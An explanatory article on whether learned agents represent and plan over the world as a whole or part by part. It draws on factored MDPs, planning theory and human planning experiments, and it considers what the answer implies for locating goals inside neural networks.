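# Factored and unified world models in learned agents, and what they mean for finding goals inside networks

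## What does it mean for an agent's world model to be factored or unified?

A world model is whatever inside an agent predicts how its surroundings will change, whether or not the agent acts. An agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as an animal, a robot or a chess program. Its world model can be unified, treating the situation as a single whole, or factored, treating it as a set of parts that mostly follow their own rules. Planning can also be unified, comparing complete futures, or factored, working out what to do about each part and then combining the results. Decision theory, psychology and machine learning all bear on which of these capable learners tend towards. The answer matters for AI safety because researchers want to examine a trained network's internals to learn what it is trying to bring about, and where they should look depends on how the network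 plans.

### Basic terms

Suppose a computer program controls a crane above a floor of 100 squares, arranged in a 10-by-10 grid. A red crate, a blue crate and a green crate stand on the floor. Each square has room for all three, so a crate can be on any square regardless of where the others are. At every step the program either moves one crate to a neighbouring square or waits.

A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next. For the crane, the state is the positions of the three crates. An action is one of the program's 13 options at each step, which are to move one of the three crates in one of four directions or to wait. A reward is a number that scores each step. Here, the program loses one point per step for every crate not yet on its own painted bay. A policy is the rule that selects actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist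 Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability for each action.

The value function gives the total future reward expected from a state, or from an action taken in it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as a measure of immediate performance and value as a measure of long-run performance. If the red crate were the only one and stood two squares from its bay, the program would lose one point at the next step, but the value of the state would be −2 because the crate needs two moves to reach it.

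Planning means using a world model to try out actions before taking them. In the standard version, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls decision-time planning, the agent searches over possible futures from the current state, scores each by its rewards, takes the first action of the best one, and then repeats the search from the new state. The search grows quickly with the number of steps. With 13 options per step, looking five steps ahead already means 371,293 action sequences. An agent can also act well without planning. It could move the crates just as competently by looking up a good action for each state in a table.

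The term "world model" is, in Zhu's words, "surprisingly ambiguous", since authors apply it to predictors of physical dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Two narrower uses matter most here. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an approximation of the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state from the current state and the chosen action. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a weaker definition, under which a network has a world model if some simple function of its internal activity yields a simplified picture of the current state of the world. This definition leaves out the effects of actions. For the crane, the weaker definition requires only a record of where red is. The stronger one also requires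 the rule that moving red east changes its column by one, and a planner needs both the record and the rule.

There is some reason to expect any capable agent to have a transition model, whether or not its designers put one there. Richens and colleagues considered agents that accept goals made of several sub-goals in sequence, in a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. They proved that if such an agent succeeds often enough, compared with the best possible agent, then its policy determines an approximate transition function. Their method offers the agent either-or goals. The agent's choice between two incompatible options shows which is more likely to succeed, and the transition probabilities can be estimated from enough such choices. For a transition with even odds, perfect performance on goals of 51 sub-goals determines the probability to within 0.1. An agent that is good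 only at goals one step away need not contain such a model. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. These proofs show that a policy contains this information, but not how the information is represented. A policy could determine the crane's transition function equally well by listing a million states or by tracking three crates separately.

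### Four questions that come apart

Each of the three crates can be on any of 100 squares, so there are 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 possible states. A joint representation gives each state its own place, like a row of a million cells with exactly one switched on. A factored representation stores each crate's position separately, in three rows of 100 cells with one switched on in each row, for a total of 300 cells. Adding a fourth crate would increase the joint representation to 100 million cells and the factored one to 400.

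The two forms carry the same information when every object's position is known, but differ when positions are uncertain. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give formulas for how many independent numbers each form needs to track a set of beliefs. For the crane, the joint form needs 999,999 and the factored form needs 297. But the factored form can lose information. Suppose an operator reports that red and blue share a square, without saying which. The factored form can record that red is equally likely to be on any square, and likewise blue, but these two probabilities together imply only a one-in-a-hundred chance that the crates share a square, when it is certain that they do. Shai and colleagues show that the factored form loses nothing when the parts are independent given what the agent has observed, and discards information otherwise.

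Whether an agent's stored state is factored, whether its transition model is factored, whether it plans per object, and whether its goal is a sum of per-object terms are four separate questions. A "yes" to one does not imply a "yes" to another, though they are easy to confuse.

In the transition model described so far, red's next position depends only on its current position and what the crane does. Three tables of 100 by 100 entries therefore cover the effects of any one action, 30,000 entries in total, where a single table over joint states would need a trillion. A decision problem with this kind of structure is called a factored MDP (Markov decision process). Its state is a list of variables, each of which depends on only a few others from one step to the next. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes an office robot whose state has six features, including its location,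 whether it has coffee and whether anyone has asked for some. The features combine into 400 states. A full transition table for moving the robot one way around the office has 160,000 entries, and the factored version has 66. If the robot also delivers coffee when it reaches the office, what happens to the coffee depends on where the robot is, and the factored model grows to 118 entries. A factored transition model can therefore stay small when some parts depend on each other, but it saves little when every part depends on all the others. If the crane's floor were crowded and crates blocked each other's way, the program could still store three separate positions, but predicting red's next square would require all three.

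If the crates can move without blocking one another, both the stored state and the transition model are factored, but the program can still plan by whole-state search, which compares complete future situations that include every crate's position. It applies a candidate action, updates the three positions, adds up the penalties, and treats the result as one future among hundreds of thousands. The compact model reduces the computation each step takes but doesn't divide the search into smaller ones.

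The alternative, per-object planning, works out what to do about each crate separately and then combines the results. Each sub-problem has only 100 states. But there is only one crane, and the plans for red and green may both require it at the same step. Turning the separate plans into one action is called arbitration. Suppose red is two squares from its bay, blue five and green nine. Alone, the crates would lose 2, 5 and 9 points, or 16 in total. With a single crane, the best order is nearest first, which brings red home after 2 steps, blue after 7 and green after 16, for a total loss of 25 points. The opposite order loses 39. The true value of the state is therefore −25, while the separate values sum to −16, even though the state, the transition model and the reward can all be divided by crate.

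Koller and Parr (2013) point out in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* that factored dynamics and rewards usually do not produce a value function with the same structure. The value eventually depends on every variable that influences any reward, even indirectly.

For the crane, the simple rule "nearest crate first" is enough to get the best behaviour from three separate routes. In other cases, combining separate routes can fail. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a rat with two good routes to a big cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two routes could send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that combined the goals before planning would collect all three.

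With the painted bays, the crane's goal is a sum of per-object terms, one penalty per crate. If the reward changed so that the program lost a point at every step unless all three crates stood in the same row, the stored state and the transition tables would stay the same, but whether a row was right for the red crate would depend on where the blue and green crates were.

Coupling is any dependence between parts that makes separate plans interfere. It can come from the dynamics (crates that block each other), from a shared action (plans that need the same crane) or from the goal (a goal about rows). Whether splitting up the planning is a good idea depends largely on how much coupling the problem contains.

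### How a neural network holds information

The code of a hand-written crane program shows how it stores its crates, but a neural network is harder to read because training produces no labelled slots. The network consists of layers of simple units. Its weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed, while its activations are the numbers the units compute for a particular input. Roughly, the weights would hold what the network has learned about how crates move, and the activations would show the red crate's current position. If a layer has 500 units, its activations at any moment form a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular weighted mix of units, and several directions together span a subspace, as two directions span a plane. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the widely held hypothesis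 that networks often encode meaningful variables as directions or low-dimensional subspaces. A factored network might keep the red crate's position in one subspace and the blue crate's in another at right angles to it. The vocabulary is not settled. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that "feature" may mean a single unit, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary of directions, or a component of a circuit.

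The standard tool for extracting such information is the probe, a simple model trained to predict a given quantity from a network's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) defines a linear probe's prediction as Wᵀa + b, where a is the list of activations and the researcher fits W and b to examples. To probe the crane's network, a researcher would record its activations in thousands of situations, fit W and b to predict red's column, and check the predictions on new situations.

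A probe that passes this check shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it or stores it in factored form. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. As Li and colleagues illustrate, one half of a layer could contain a perfect model of the world while all later computation uses only the other half. A linear probe could also read red's column perfectly from a joint representation with a million cells, by adding up the 100,000 cells in which red is in that column. The number of dimensions that the activations fill is better evidence of whether the storage is factored, and Shai and colleagues measure it.

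To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers change its activations or weights and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. Li and colleagues recount a well-known case from 2017, in which a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. With the crane, one would shift the activations along the direction for red's column by the amount that corresponds to three squares, then see whether the crane moves red as if red stood three squares further east. Even a successful result needs careful interpretation, because *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* notes that a change along one direction can disturb other things that correlate with it.

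### The question about goals

Goal detection means examining an agent's internals to find out what it is trying to bring about. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that no established methodology exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. There is also no agreement on what having a goal requires. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, recall the old example of the thermostat, which people describe as trying to keep a room warm whether or not anything inside it represents that aim. Some philosophers accept such talk as a useful way to predict behaviour, while others hold that having a goal requires an internal representation of it. Goal detection can work only if the agent has such a representation.

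Textbook diagrams make finding an agent's goal look straightforward. The one in *Reinforcement Learning* shows the goal as a separate component that feeds into the choice of action. A crane program that runs whole-state search could be built that way, with one scoring rule that it applies to every future it considers. A researcher who found the rule would know what the program was for, and could edit the rule to send the crates elsewhere.

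A second program could consist of three small planners, one per crate, and a rule that gives the crane to whichever crate is nearest its bay. If the whole-state program searches far enough ahead, the two programs can move the same crates in the same order, so an observer could not tell them apart. Internally, though, each small planner contains one target square and no information about the other crates. The arbitration rule contains no target, but it affects the outcome as much as the targets do, because the same three planners would produce different behaviour under a rule that always served green first. A method that searches for one stored goal assumes that the goal is in one place, but an agent made of many small planners may have no such place.

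## When can planning be split up as well as the model?

The crane program has a factored state, a factored transition model and a reward that is a sum over crates, yet its separate plans still give the wrong value for a state. This error is harmless under the rule "nearest crate first", but in other problems it ruins the plan. Decision theorists and planning researchers have worked out much of what determines whether the error matters.

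### A ring of four computers

Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, illustrate the factored MDP with an administrator who looks after a ring of four computers. When one computer fails, the next in the ring becomes more likely to fail. At each step the administrator can reboot one computer or do nothing, and earns money for each working computer.

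The state is x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), where xᵢ is 1 if computer i works and 0 if it has failed. That makes 16 states. The parents of a variable are the variables that directly influence it from one step to the next. Here, each computer's parents are itself and its predecessor in the ring. The probability of moving from state x to state x′ under action a is a product with one local term per variable:

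P(x′ | x, a) = P₁(x₁′ | parents of x₁, a) × … × P₄(x₄′ | parents of x₄, a)

The reward R(x) = R₁(x₁) + … + R₄(x₄) is a sum of local terms, one per computer. In a general factored MDP, each reward term may depend on a few variables and on the action. A rebooted computer always works at the next step. The local terms for the other computers are as follows.

| Computer now | Predecessor now | Chance of working at the next step |
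|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 0.95 |
| Working | Failed | 0.475 |
| Failed | Working | 0.0475 |
| Failed | Failed | 0.0238 |

Suppose computer 1 has failed, the other three work, and the administrator reboots computer 1. The chance that all four work at the next step is 1 × 0.475 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 43%. Computer 2 has only a 0.475 chance of working because its predecessor, computer 1, is down at the moment of the reboot. If the administrator does nothing, the chance that all four work is 2%.

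A single table over whole states would need 5 × 16 × 16 = 1,280 entries, one for each combination of action, current state and next state. The four numbers above and the rule for reboots replace that table, and they would also describe a ring of 40 computers, which has over a trillion states.

A model this small also takes little computation to learn. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) gives a learning algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of entries in the factored model, even where the number of states is exponentially larger. The algorithm needs the list of parents in advance, as well as an existing method for approximate planning, which is the harder requirement to meet.

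### Why value does not stay local

The administrator's job has no end date, so the total reward would be infinite without some adjustment. The usual adjustment is a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step from now and 0.81 if it arrives in two. A machine that earns 1 at every step, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

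Value spreads beyond the local terms because variables influence one another. Koller and Parr trace this influence one step at a time. The expected value, one step ahead, of a function of some variables is a function of those variables' parents. For example, if the administrator does nothing, the earnings of computer 3 at the next step depend on whether it is working then, which depends on the current condition of computers 2 and 3. Its chance of working two steps from now also depends on computer 1, because computer 1 affects computer 2 at the next step. At three steps, all four computers matter. If the other computers are all working now, a failure in computer 1 makes no difference to computer 3 at the next step, but it lowers computer 3's chance of working at the step after that from 88% to 67%.

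A shared action can also make the parts' values depend on each other, even when no part influences another. Suppose a repairer can fix one of two broken machines per step, and each machine earns 1 per step after its repair and never fails again. With a discount factor of 0.9, a machine that is repaired immediately is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Two separate planners would get a total of 18, because each assumes that its machine has the repairer to itself. But one machine has to wait a step, which reduces its value to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the pair is worth 17.1. A learning agent with a separately trained value module for each object can overestimate in the same way.

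Subtracting a constant would not correct the error. The pair is worth 20 when both machines work, 19 when one works and 17.1 when neither does. A working first machine therefore adds 1 if the second works, but 1.9 if the second is broken, because the repairer can then go straight to the second. A sum with one term per machine would have to give the first machine the same value in both cases.

An inaccurate value can still lead to the right decision, depending on how the agent uses it. Suppose machine A would earn 2 per step once repaired and can wait indefinitely, while machine B would earn 1.5 per step but will be scrapped unless it is repaired now. Taken separately, A is worth 18 and B is worth 13.5. An arbitration rule that repairs the more valuable machine first would choose A, lose B and collect 18. Repairing B first yields 13.5 + 0.9 × 18 = 29.7.

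Koller and Parr use a better rule. For each action they calculate a bonus, the expected value of taking that action now minus that of doing nothing. Repairing A has a bonus of only 18 − 16.2 = 1.8, since A will still be there at the next step. Repairing B has a bonus of 13.5, so B comes first. When value is a sum of local functions and each action affects few variables, each bonus also depends on few variables. The policy then fits into a list of conditions sorted by bonus, each paired with an action, and the agent takes the first action whose condition matches the current state. With five two-valued variables, and so 32 states, the list has 18 entries. The gap grows quickly with more variables, because the length of the list depends on the number of actions and the size of their local conditions, not on the number of states.

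### Value as a sum of small functions

Exact values can depend jointly on all parts of the state and still be close to a sum of terms for the separate parts. For the two identical machines, the formula 17.325 + 1.45 × (number of working machines) is within 0.225 of the true value in every state. *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 1999) uses this idea to evaluate policies. Its method starts with an additive function and carries out one step of the exact calculation, which generally produces a function that is not additive. It then replaces the result with a nearby additive function and repeats.

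Guestrin and colleagues write the approximate value as

V(x) = w₀ + w₁h₁(x) + … + wₖhₖ(x)

where each h is a fixed function of a few variables and each w is a weight to be found. For the ring, hᵢ can simply be 1 when computer i works and 0 when it does not. Richer versions add functions of neighbouring pairs.

One of their two methods finds the weights by linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum subject to a list of inequalities. In its exact form, the program has one unknown for the value of each state. The inequalities require this value to be at least the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, whichever action is taken. For the two machines, one of the inequalities is V(both broken) ≥ 0.9 × V(one broken). The smallest numbers that satisfy all the inequalities are the true values. A ring of 40 computers would need over a trillion unknowns and, with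 41 actions, about 45 trillion inequalities. Writing the value as a weighted sum reduces the unknowns to 41 weights but doesn't reduce the number of inequalities.

To remove them, Guestrin and colleagues first observe that all the inequalities for one action hold if the tightest one does. So it is enough to find the maximum, over all states, of a certain sum of small functions. Finding that maximum does not require a list of states. Suppose the sum is

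f₁(x₁, x₂) + f₂(x₁, x₃) + f₃(x₂, x₄) + f₄(x₃, x₄)

and each variable is 0 or 1. Only f₃ and f₄ involve x₄. For each of the four combinations of x₂ and x₃, one picks the better value of x₄ and writes the result into a new small table. That eliminates x₄, and the same procedure then eliminates the other variables in turn. The calculation takes 23 arithmetic operations, compared with 63 for checking every state.

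The method then turns each small table into a few inequalities. The resulting program allows the same weights as the original, so the only approximation is writing value as a sum. For four computers the new program is larger, with 204 constraints instead of 80. But its size grows with the square of the number of computers in the ring, while the original more than doubles with each computer added.

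Guestrin and colleagues report results on problems with over 10⁴⁰ states, far too many for any method that lists them all. On the administrator's networks, the running time of their approximate planners grew polynomially with the number of computers. How the parts connect matters because the running time depends on the largest table that the elimination creates. In one network, every computer could affect a central one, so the tables covered the whole network and the running time grew exponentially. Guestrin and colleagues reduced it by using the fact that the central computer received data from only one other computer at any one step. More generally, a variable with many possible influences can still be manageable if few of them are active at once.

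An additive value function can come from planning done jointly for all the parts. The weights come from one calculation that covers every computer, so each computer's weight includes the harm its failure would do to the others. For a network with a central server, Guestrin and colleagues obtained a policy of repairing the server if it had failed, and otherwise repairing any other failed machine. A planner that counted only the server's own earnings would miss an important reason to repair it first.

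In another of their test problems, an additive function gave the optimal policy even though the goal involved every variable at once. The agent controls a row of switches and gets a reward only when all of them are on. Turning on a switch requires all the earlier ones to be on, and it turns those earlier ones off. Starting from all off, the best policy passes through every combination, counting up in binary, which takes 1,023 steps with 10 switches. The true values are all different, but a sum with one term per switch is enough because a binary number is itself a sum. Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on put all the states in the right order, so the agent only has to move to the highest state it can reach next.

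### Problems with no compact policy

Allender, Arora and colleagues proved in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* that some factored MDPs have no good compact policy, given a standard assumption from complexity theory. The difficulty is therefore not just in finding the policy, as it is with map colouring. If three colours are enough for a map, the colouring is short to write down, however long it takes to find.

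Compactness here is measured by the size of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that takes in the state and outputs an action. A circuit counts as small if the number of gates is at most polynomial in the length of the problem's description. This covers nearly any form in which a policy might be stored, including neural networks of moderate size. The theorem concerns a family of factored MDPs with two actions, few parents per variable and a reward that depends on a single variable. For infinitely many members of the family, no small circuit computes a policy that earns even a thousandth of the best possible reward.

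The assumption is that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. P/poly is the class of problems that small circuits can solve. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems in PSPACE have no small circuits.

The proof relies on a game between two players, Arthur and Merlin. Arthur has limited computing time and a coin, and Merlin has unlimited computing power. Merlin tries to convince Arthur that the answer to a question is yes, while Arthur sends challenges chosen by coin flips and checks the replies. Earlier researchers had shown that every problem in PSPACE has a game of this kind in which Merlin can always convince Arthur if the true answer is yes, and almost always fails if it is no.

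Allender and colleagues turn this game into a decision problem. The state is everything in Arthur's memory, with one variable per bit. Each bit's next value depends on only a few neighbouring bits, as in any simple computer, so the transition model is factored. The agent plays Merlin, sending a 0 or a 1 whenever Merlin would, and earns a reward if Arthur accepts at the end. The best policy is therefore Merlin's best strategy.

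Now suppose that a small circuit computed a good policy. It could take Merlin's place, and a slightly larger circuit could then play both sides of the game many times and answer yes if Arthur ever accepted. That circuit would still be small, and it would solve the original problem. But we can choose an original problem that no small circuit solves, and in that case no small circuit can compute a good policy.

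A set of small planners with a simple arbitration rule is itself a small circuit, so no such arrangement can do well on these problems. Whole-state search could, but only by using more than a polynomial amount of computation at the moment of decision. Allender and colleagues note that one can choose the underlying problem so that any small policy does badly on a substantial fraction of states. However, these are deliberately constructed worst cases. The theorem proves that a factored model does not guarantee a compact plan, but it does not show how often a robot or an animal would meet a problem of this kind.

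### Simple rules with complicated values

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a much simpler case in which the rules are local but the values are not. An agent can flip any two switches in a row with each action, and it earns a reward when all the switches are off. The transition model is fully factored, since each switch's next position depends only on its current position and the action. But flipping two switches never changes whether the number that are on is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward exactly when that number is even.

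Flipping any one switch changes whether the reward is within reach. If all arrangements of the switches are equally likely, knowing every switch but one doesn't help predict this. The best prediction from a sum with one term per switch is therefore one half for every state.

Zhu and colleagues prove that small circuits of fixed depth can compute the rules and the reward in this problem but cannot compute the values. They extend the result to a broad class that they call majority MDPs, in which the agent steps through the bits of the state and can flip each one. These results need no unproved assumption, unlike the theorem of Allender and colleagues, but they are much weaker, because a circuit whose depth grows with the number of switches can easily work out whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even by going along the row. The policy for the switches is simple even though the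 values are not, because the agent only needs to flip pairs of switches that are on until none are left.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the same gap in ordinary control problems. They trained small neural networks to reproduce the transition function, the reward function and the action values in five simulated robot tasks, including walking and hopping. The relative error was consistently much higher for the action values than for the other two. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a simulated robot hardly moves in one time step, so a network that copied the current state would already have a low relative error as a transition model. Also, the target action values were themselves estimates from a trained agent.

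Factored structure can also affect how much experience an agent needs. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) compares two kinds of learner on a problem that works like a combination lock. The agent makes a series of two-way choices, each of which sets one variable. At the last step, every variable that disagrees with the secret code changes to a special symbol. The reward is 1 if no variable shows the symbol and 0 otherwise. Each variable evolves independently, but the agent is rewarded only if all of them are right.

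A model-based learner tries to work out the rules, and in the lock problem it can see which variables changed. One failed attempt is enough to reveal the code, because it shows which choices were wrong. Sun and colleagues define a model-free learner as one that never sees the state, only the scores that a set of candidate value functions or policies give to it. In the lock problem, every candidate gives the final state the same score, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model-free learner therefore finds out only that the code was wrong, and has to try codes one after another. With 20 choices, there are over a million codes. Sun and colleagues prove that the number of attempts grows exponentially for every model-free learner, but only polynomially for their model-based one.

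The result depends on which candidate functions the model-free learner has. Sun and colleagues show that adding functions that test one variable at a time lets the learner see the state again, so it no longer needs exponentially many samples. The advantage therefore comes from access to the separate variables, which a learner can have without building a model. Their model-based learner must start with a set of candidate models that includes the true one.

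Once the agent knows the code, planning for the lock splits up perfectly, even though the reward is not a sum. Each choice affects only one variable, so the agent can set each variable correctly without considering the others. When a goal requires several things at once, the agent can plan for each separately as long as working on one doesn't disturb the others.

### Subgoals that undo each other

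Researchers in classical planning faced the same question in the early 1970s. In classical planning, actions have deterministic effects, and there are no rewards along the way. The goal is a list of conditions that must all hold at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions that achieves them. The obvious way to divide the work is to achieve one condition at a time.

The Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, is a small problem that this approach fails on. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. A robot hand can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

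Suppose the planner begins with "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B. Now it has to put B on C, but A is on top of B. It moves A to the table, puts B on C, and then puts A back on B. The plan takes five moves, and two of them only undo and redo the first subgoal.

If the planner begins with "B on C" instead, it achieves this in one move, but A is now at the bottom of a stack of three. To reach A, the planner has to take off B and then C, which undoes the subgoal it just achieved. If it then puts A on B, it has to take A off again to get B onto C. Working on one condition at a time in this way takes seven moves.

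The best plan takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B. The first move is a step towards "A on B" because it clears A, but the planner has to put B on C before finishing that subgoal. The plan for "B on C" falls in the middle of the plan for "A on B", so running two complete plans one after the other, in either order, won't produce the best plan.

In the 1980s the computer scientist Richard Korf classified subgoals by how much they interfere with each other. Subgoals are independent if each action changes the distance to only one of them. They are serializable if there is an order in which a planner can always achieve them without undoing an earlier one, even temporarily.

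The crane's crates are independent in this sense, as long as they do not block each other and only the number of moves matters. Red needs 2 moves, blue 5 and green 9. A blind search through whole-state plans of 16 moves, with 12 possible moves at each step, would have to cover 12¹⁶ sequences, or about 185 quadrillion. Three separate searches, with four possible moves at each step, would cover 4² + 4⁵ + 4⁹ = 263,184. Splitting the problem reduces both the number of options at each step and the number of steps in each search. A whole-state planner that keeps a record of visited states would avoid much of the work, but it could still have up to a million states to visit, compared with 300 for the separate searches.

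Suppose the crates do block each other because the three bays lie one behind another in a dead-end corridor. The subgoals are no longer independent, but with enough room outside the corridor they are serializable, because the planner can fill the innermost bay first and work outwards. If it fills the outermost bay first, it has to clear that bay again to reach the others. So the planner can handle the crates one at a time once something has worked out the right order, which depends on the whole layout.

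The Sussman anomaly's two subgoals are not serializable, because in either order, some starting positions force the planner to undo the first subgoal to achieve the second. Adding "C on the table" as a first subgoal, followed by "B on C" and then "A on B", makes them serializable. The planner can then always build the tower from the bottom up without undoing an earlier subgoal. Whether a problem can be solved one subgoal at a time therefore depends partly on which subgoals the planner is given.

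Some puzzles have no known list of this kind that places pieces one at a time. On a Rubik's Cube, once one layer is complete, fixing the pieces in the middle layer means disturbing the finished one. People get round this by memorising sequences of turns that break up the finished layer and then restore it. Korf studied programs that learned such sequences, called macro-operators. Each sequence works as a single action that leaves earlier subgoals intact, so the solver has to plan for the pieces jointly only when finding the sequences, and can then solve the puzzle piece by piece.

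In the block world and the cube, a planner can at least recover from mistakes, because every move is reversible. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that researchers also use to study trained networks, a box pushed into a corner stays there. A planner that puts one box on its target without considering the others can make the puzzle unsolvable.

### How much separate planning costs

Planning each part separately loses nothing if the parts have separate dynamics, separate actions and separate terms in the reward. If the program had three cranes, one per crate, the separate values of −2, −5 and −9 would add up to the exact total of −16, and each crane could follow its own plan.

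Making good decisions requires less than calculating exact values. Suppose the agent can work on only one part at a time, the other parts don't change in the meantime, and the discounted rewards add up. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins proved that the agent can then act optimally by calculating a number for each part from that part alone and always working on the part with the highest number. The two identical broken machines meet these conditions if we count each machine's future earnings as a single payment when it is repaired. Separate planning overstates their value by 0.9 but still chooses an optimal order. The machine that goes for scrap does not meet the conditions, because it changes while the repairer is working elsewhere.

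When the parts influence each other only weakly, the loss from splitting up planning can be small. For networks of up to ten computers, Guestrin and colleagues compared approximate values with the true ones. In a star-shaped network with one server and up to six clients, approximating the values by a sum with one term per computer gave a 12% error, but the resulting policy was still optimal. In a ring of eight computers, a sum that also included neighbouring pairs had an error of about 10%, and its policy lost 6% of the best possible value.

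These figures are encouraging, but Guestrin and colleagues fitted the weights jointly, which lets a sum account for knock-on effects that fully separate planners would ignore. They also chose test problems that they believed had many variables and few strong interactions. They cite Herbert Simon's argument that many complex systems are made up of subsystems that interact only weakly. If he was right, the results should carry over to many real problems. The theoretical guarantee is much looser than the experimental results. At the discount of 0.95 used in the experiments, the policy can lose up to 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38 points if the approximate values of successive states are inconsistent by at most 1 point.

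Separate planning can also lose everything. Suppose the two identical broken machines from the earlier example earn 1 per step between them, but only while both are working. The best plan repairs one now and the other at the next step, and is worth 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 before repair costs. If each machine has its own planner, which takes the other machine's present condition as fixed, each planner calculates that a repair would earn nothing. If repairs cost even a little, neither planner ever repairs its machine, and the loss is 8.1 minus the cost of the two repairs.

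Only the goal differs from the version in which each machine earned its own money. The outcome also depends on what each planner assumes about the other machine. If each assumed that the other machine would soon be working, both would ask for a repair, and the pair would earn the full amount. But if one machine were beyond repair, the same assumption would lead the planner for the other machine to pay for a repair that could never earn anything.

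## Do people plan over whole situations or over parts of them?

The theory of decision problems describes when a planner can safely work on parts separately, but not what capable planners do in practice. People are the best-studied example. They plan in kitchens, building projects and board games, which have too many possibilities to search in full. They must therefore simplify somewhere, and psychologists have tested several ideas about where.

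Suppose a person, rather than a program, operates the crane. She could ignore the green crate because it isn't in the way. She could consider all three crates but imagine their movements one after another. Or she could plan a route for each crate separately and then decide which to move first. Only the last method is per-object planning, because someone who ignores the green crate can still compare complete futures that include both the red and blue crates, and someone who imagines the movements in turn can still combine them into one future before judging it.

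### Leaving obstacles out

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people choose a simplified version of a task to plan in, which they call a construal. Their model describes the world as a collection of cause-and-effect relationships, such as "moving into this obstacle stops you". A construal c is a subset of these relationships. Multiplying their probabilities together gives a simplified transition function, and the planner finds the best plan under that function, πc. The value of the construal is

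VOR(c) = U(πc) − |c|

where VOR stands for "value of representation", U(πc) is the total reward that the plan earns in the real task, and |c| is the number of relationships the planner has to keep in mind.

In the experiments, people moved a dot through an 11-by-11 maze with a fixed cross of walls in the centre and seven other obstacles. The model loses one point for each step and one for each obstacle in the construal. If the best route takes 12 steps and only two of the obstacles affect it, a construal with all seven is worth −12 − 7 = −19, and one with just those two is worth −12 − 2 = −14. If the planner left out one of those two, the plan could push the dot against an obstacle indefinitely, and the value would be far lower.

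The first experiment had 161 participants, who each completed 12 mazes. After each maze, they saw it again with one obstacle highlighted and rated how aware of that obstacle they had been, on an eight-point scale. They generally gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the formula ranks highly. But people may not remember accurately what they were aware of, so Ho and colleagues also used more objective measures. In one version, with 78 participants, the obstacles disappeared before the dot could move. Participants later saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. In another, the obstacles started hidden, and people revealed them one by one by moving the mouse over them. The formula predicted which obstacles people remembered and which they chose to reveal.

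Ho and colleagues also tested whether people simply remember whatever they looked at or passed. They had 88 new participants look at the same patterns for the same length of time without planning anything, and 80 others follow a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. The formula still explained differences in the planners' memory that these two groups' answers did not. They then compared the formula with ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the route and how often two kinds of search algorithm ran into it. On each of nine measures, from 825 participants in total, removing the formula from the combined statistical model reduced the fit the most or second most of any predictor.

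These results are good evidence that people leave things out when they plan, but much weaker evidence about whether people plan over whole situations. Only the dot moves, so the complete state is just the dot's location, and the model searches over complete states in the ordinary way. It simplifies the transition model by dropping some of its factors.

### Adding obstacles during planning

The formula specifies which construal is best but not how a person could find it. Seven obstacles allow 2⁷ = 128 construals, and Ho and colleagues calculated their predictions by planning with every one, which is much more work than planning once with all seven obstacles. They present this calculation as a standard to compare people with, and leave open how people might meet it.

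*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that takes less computation. The model starts with only the dot, the goal and the central cross. It plans a route, simulates following it, and checks each next step against the visible maze. If an obstacle is in the way, the model adds it and plans again from that point. It also gradually forgets obstacles that are no longer relevant.

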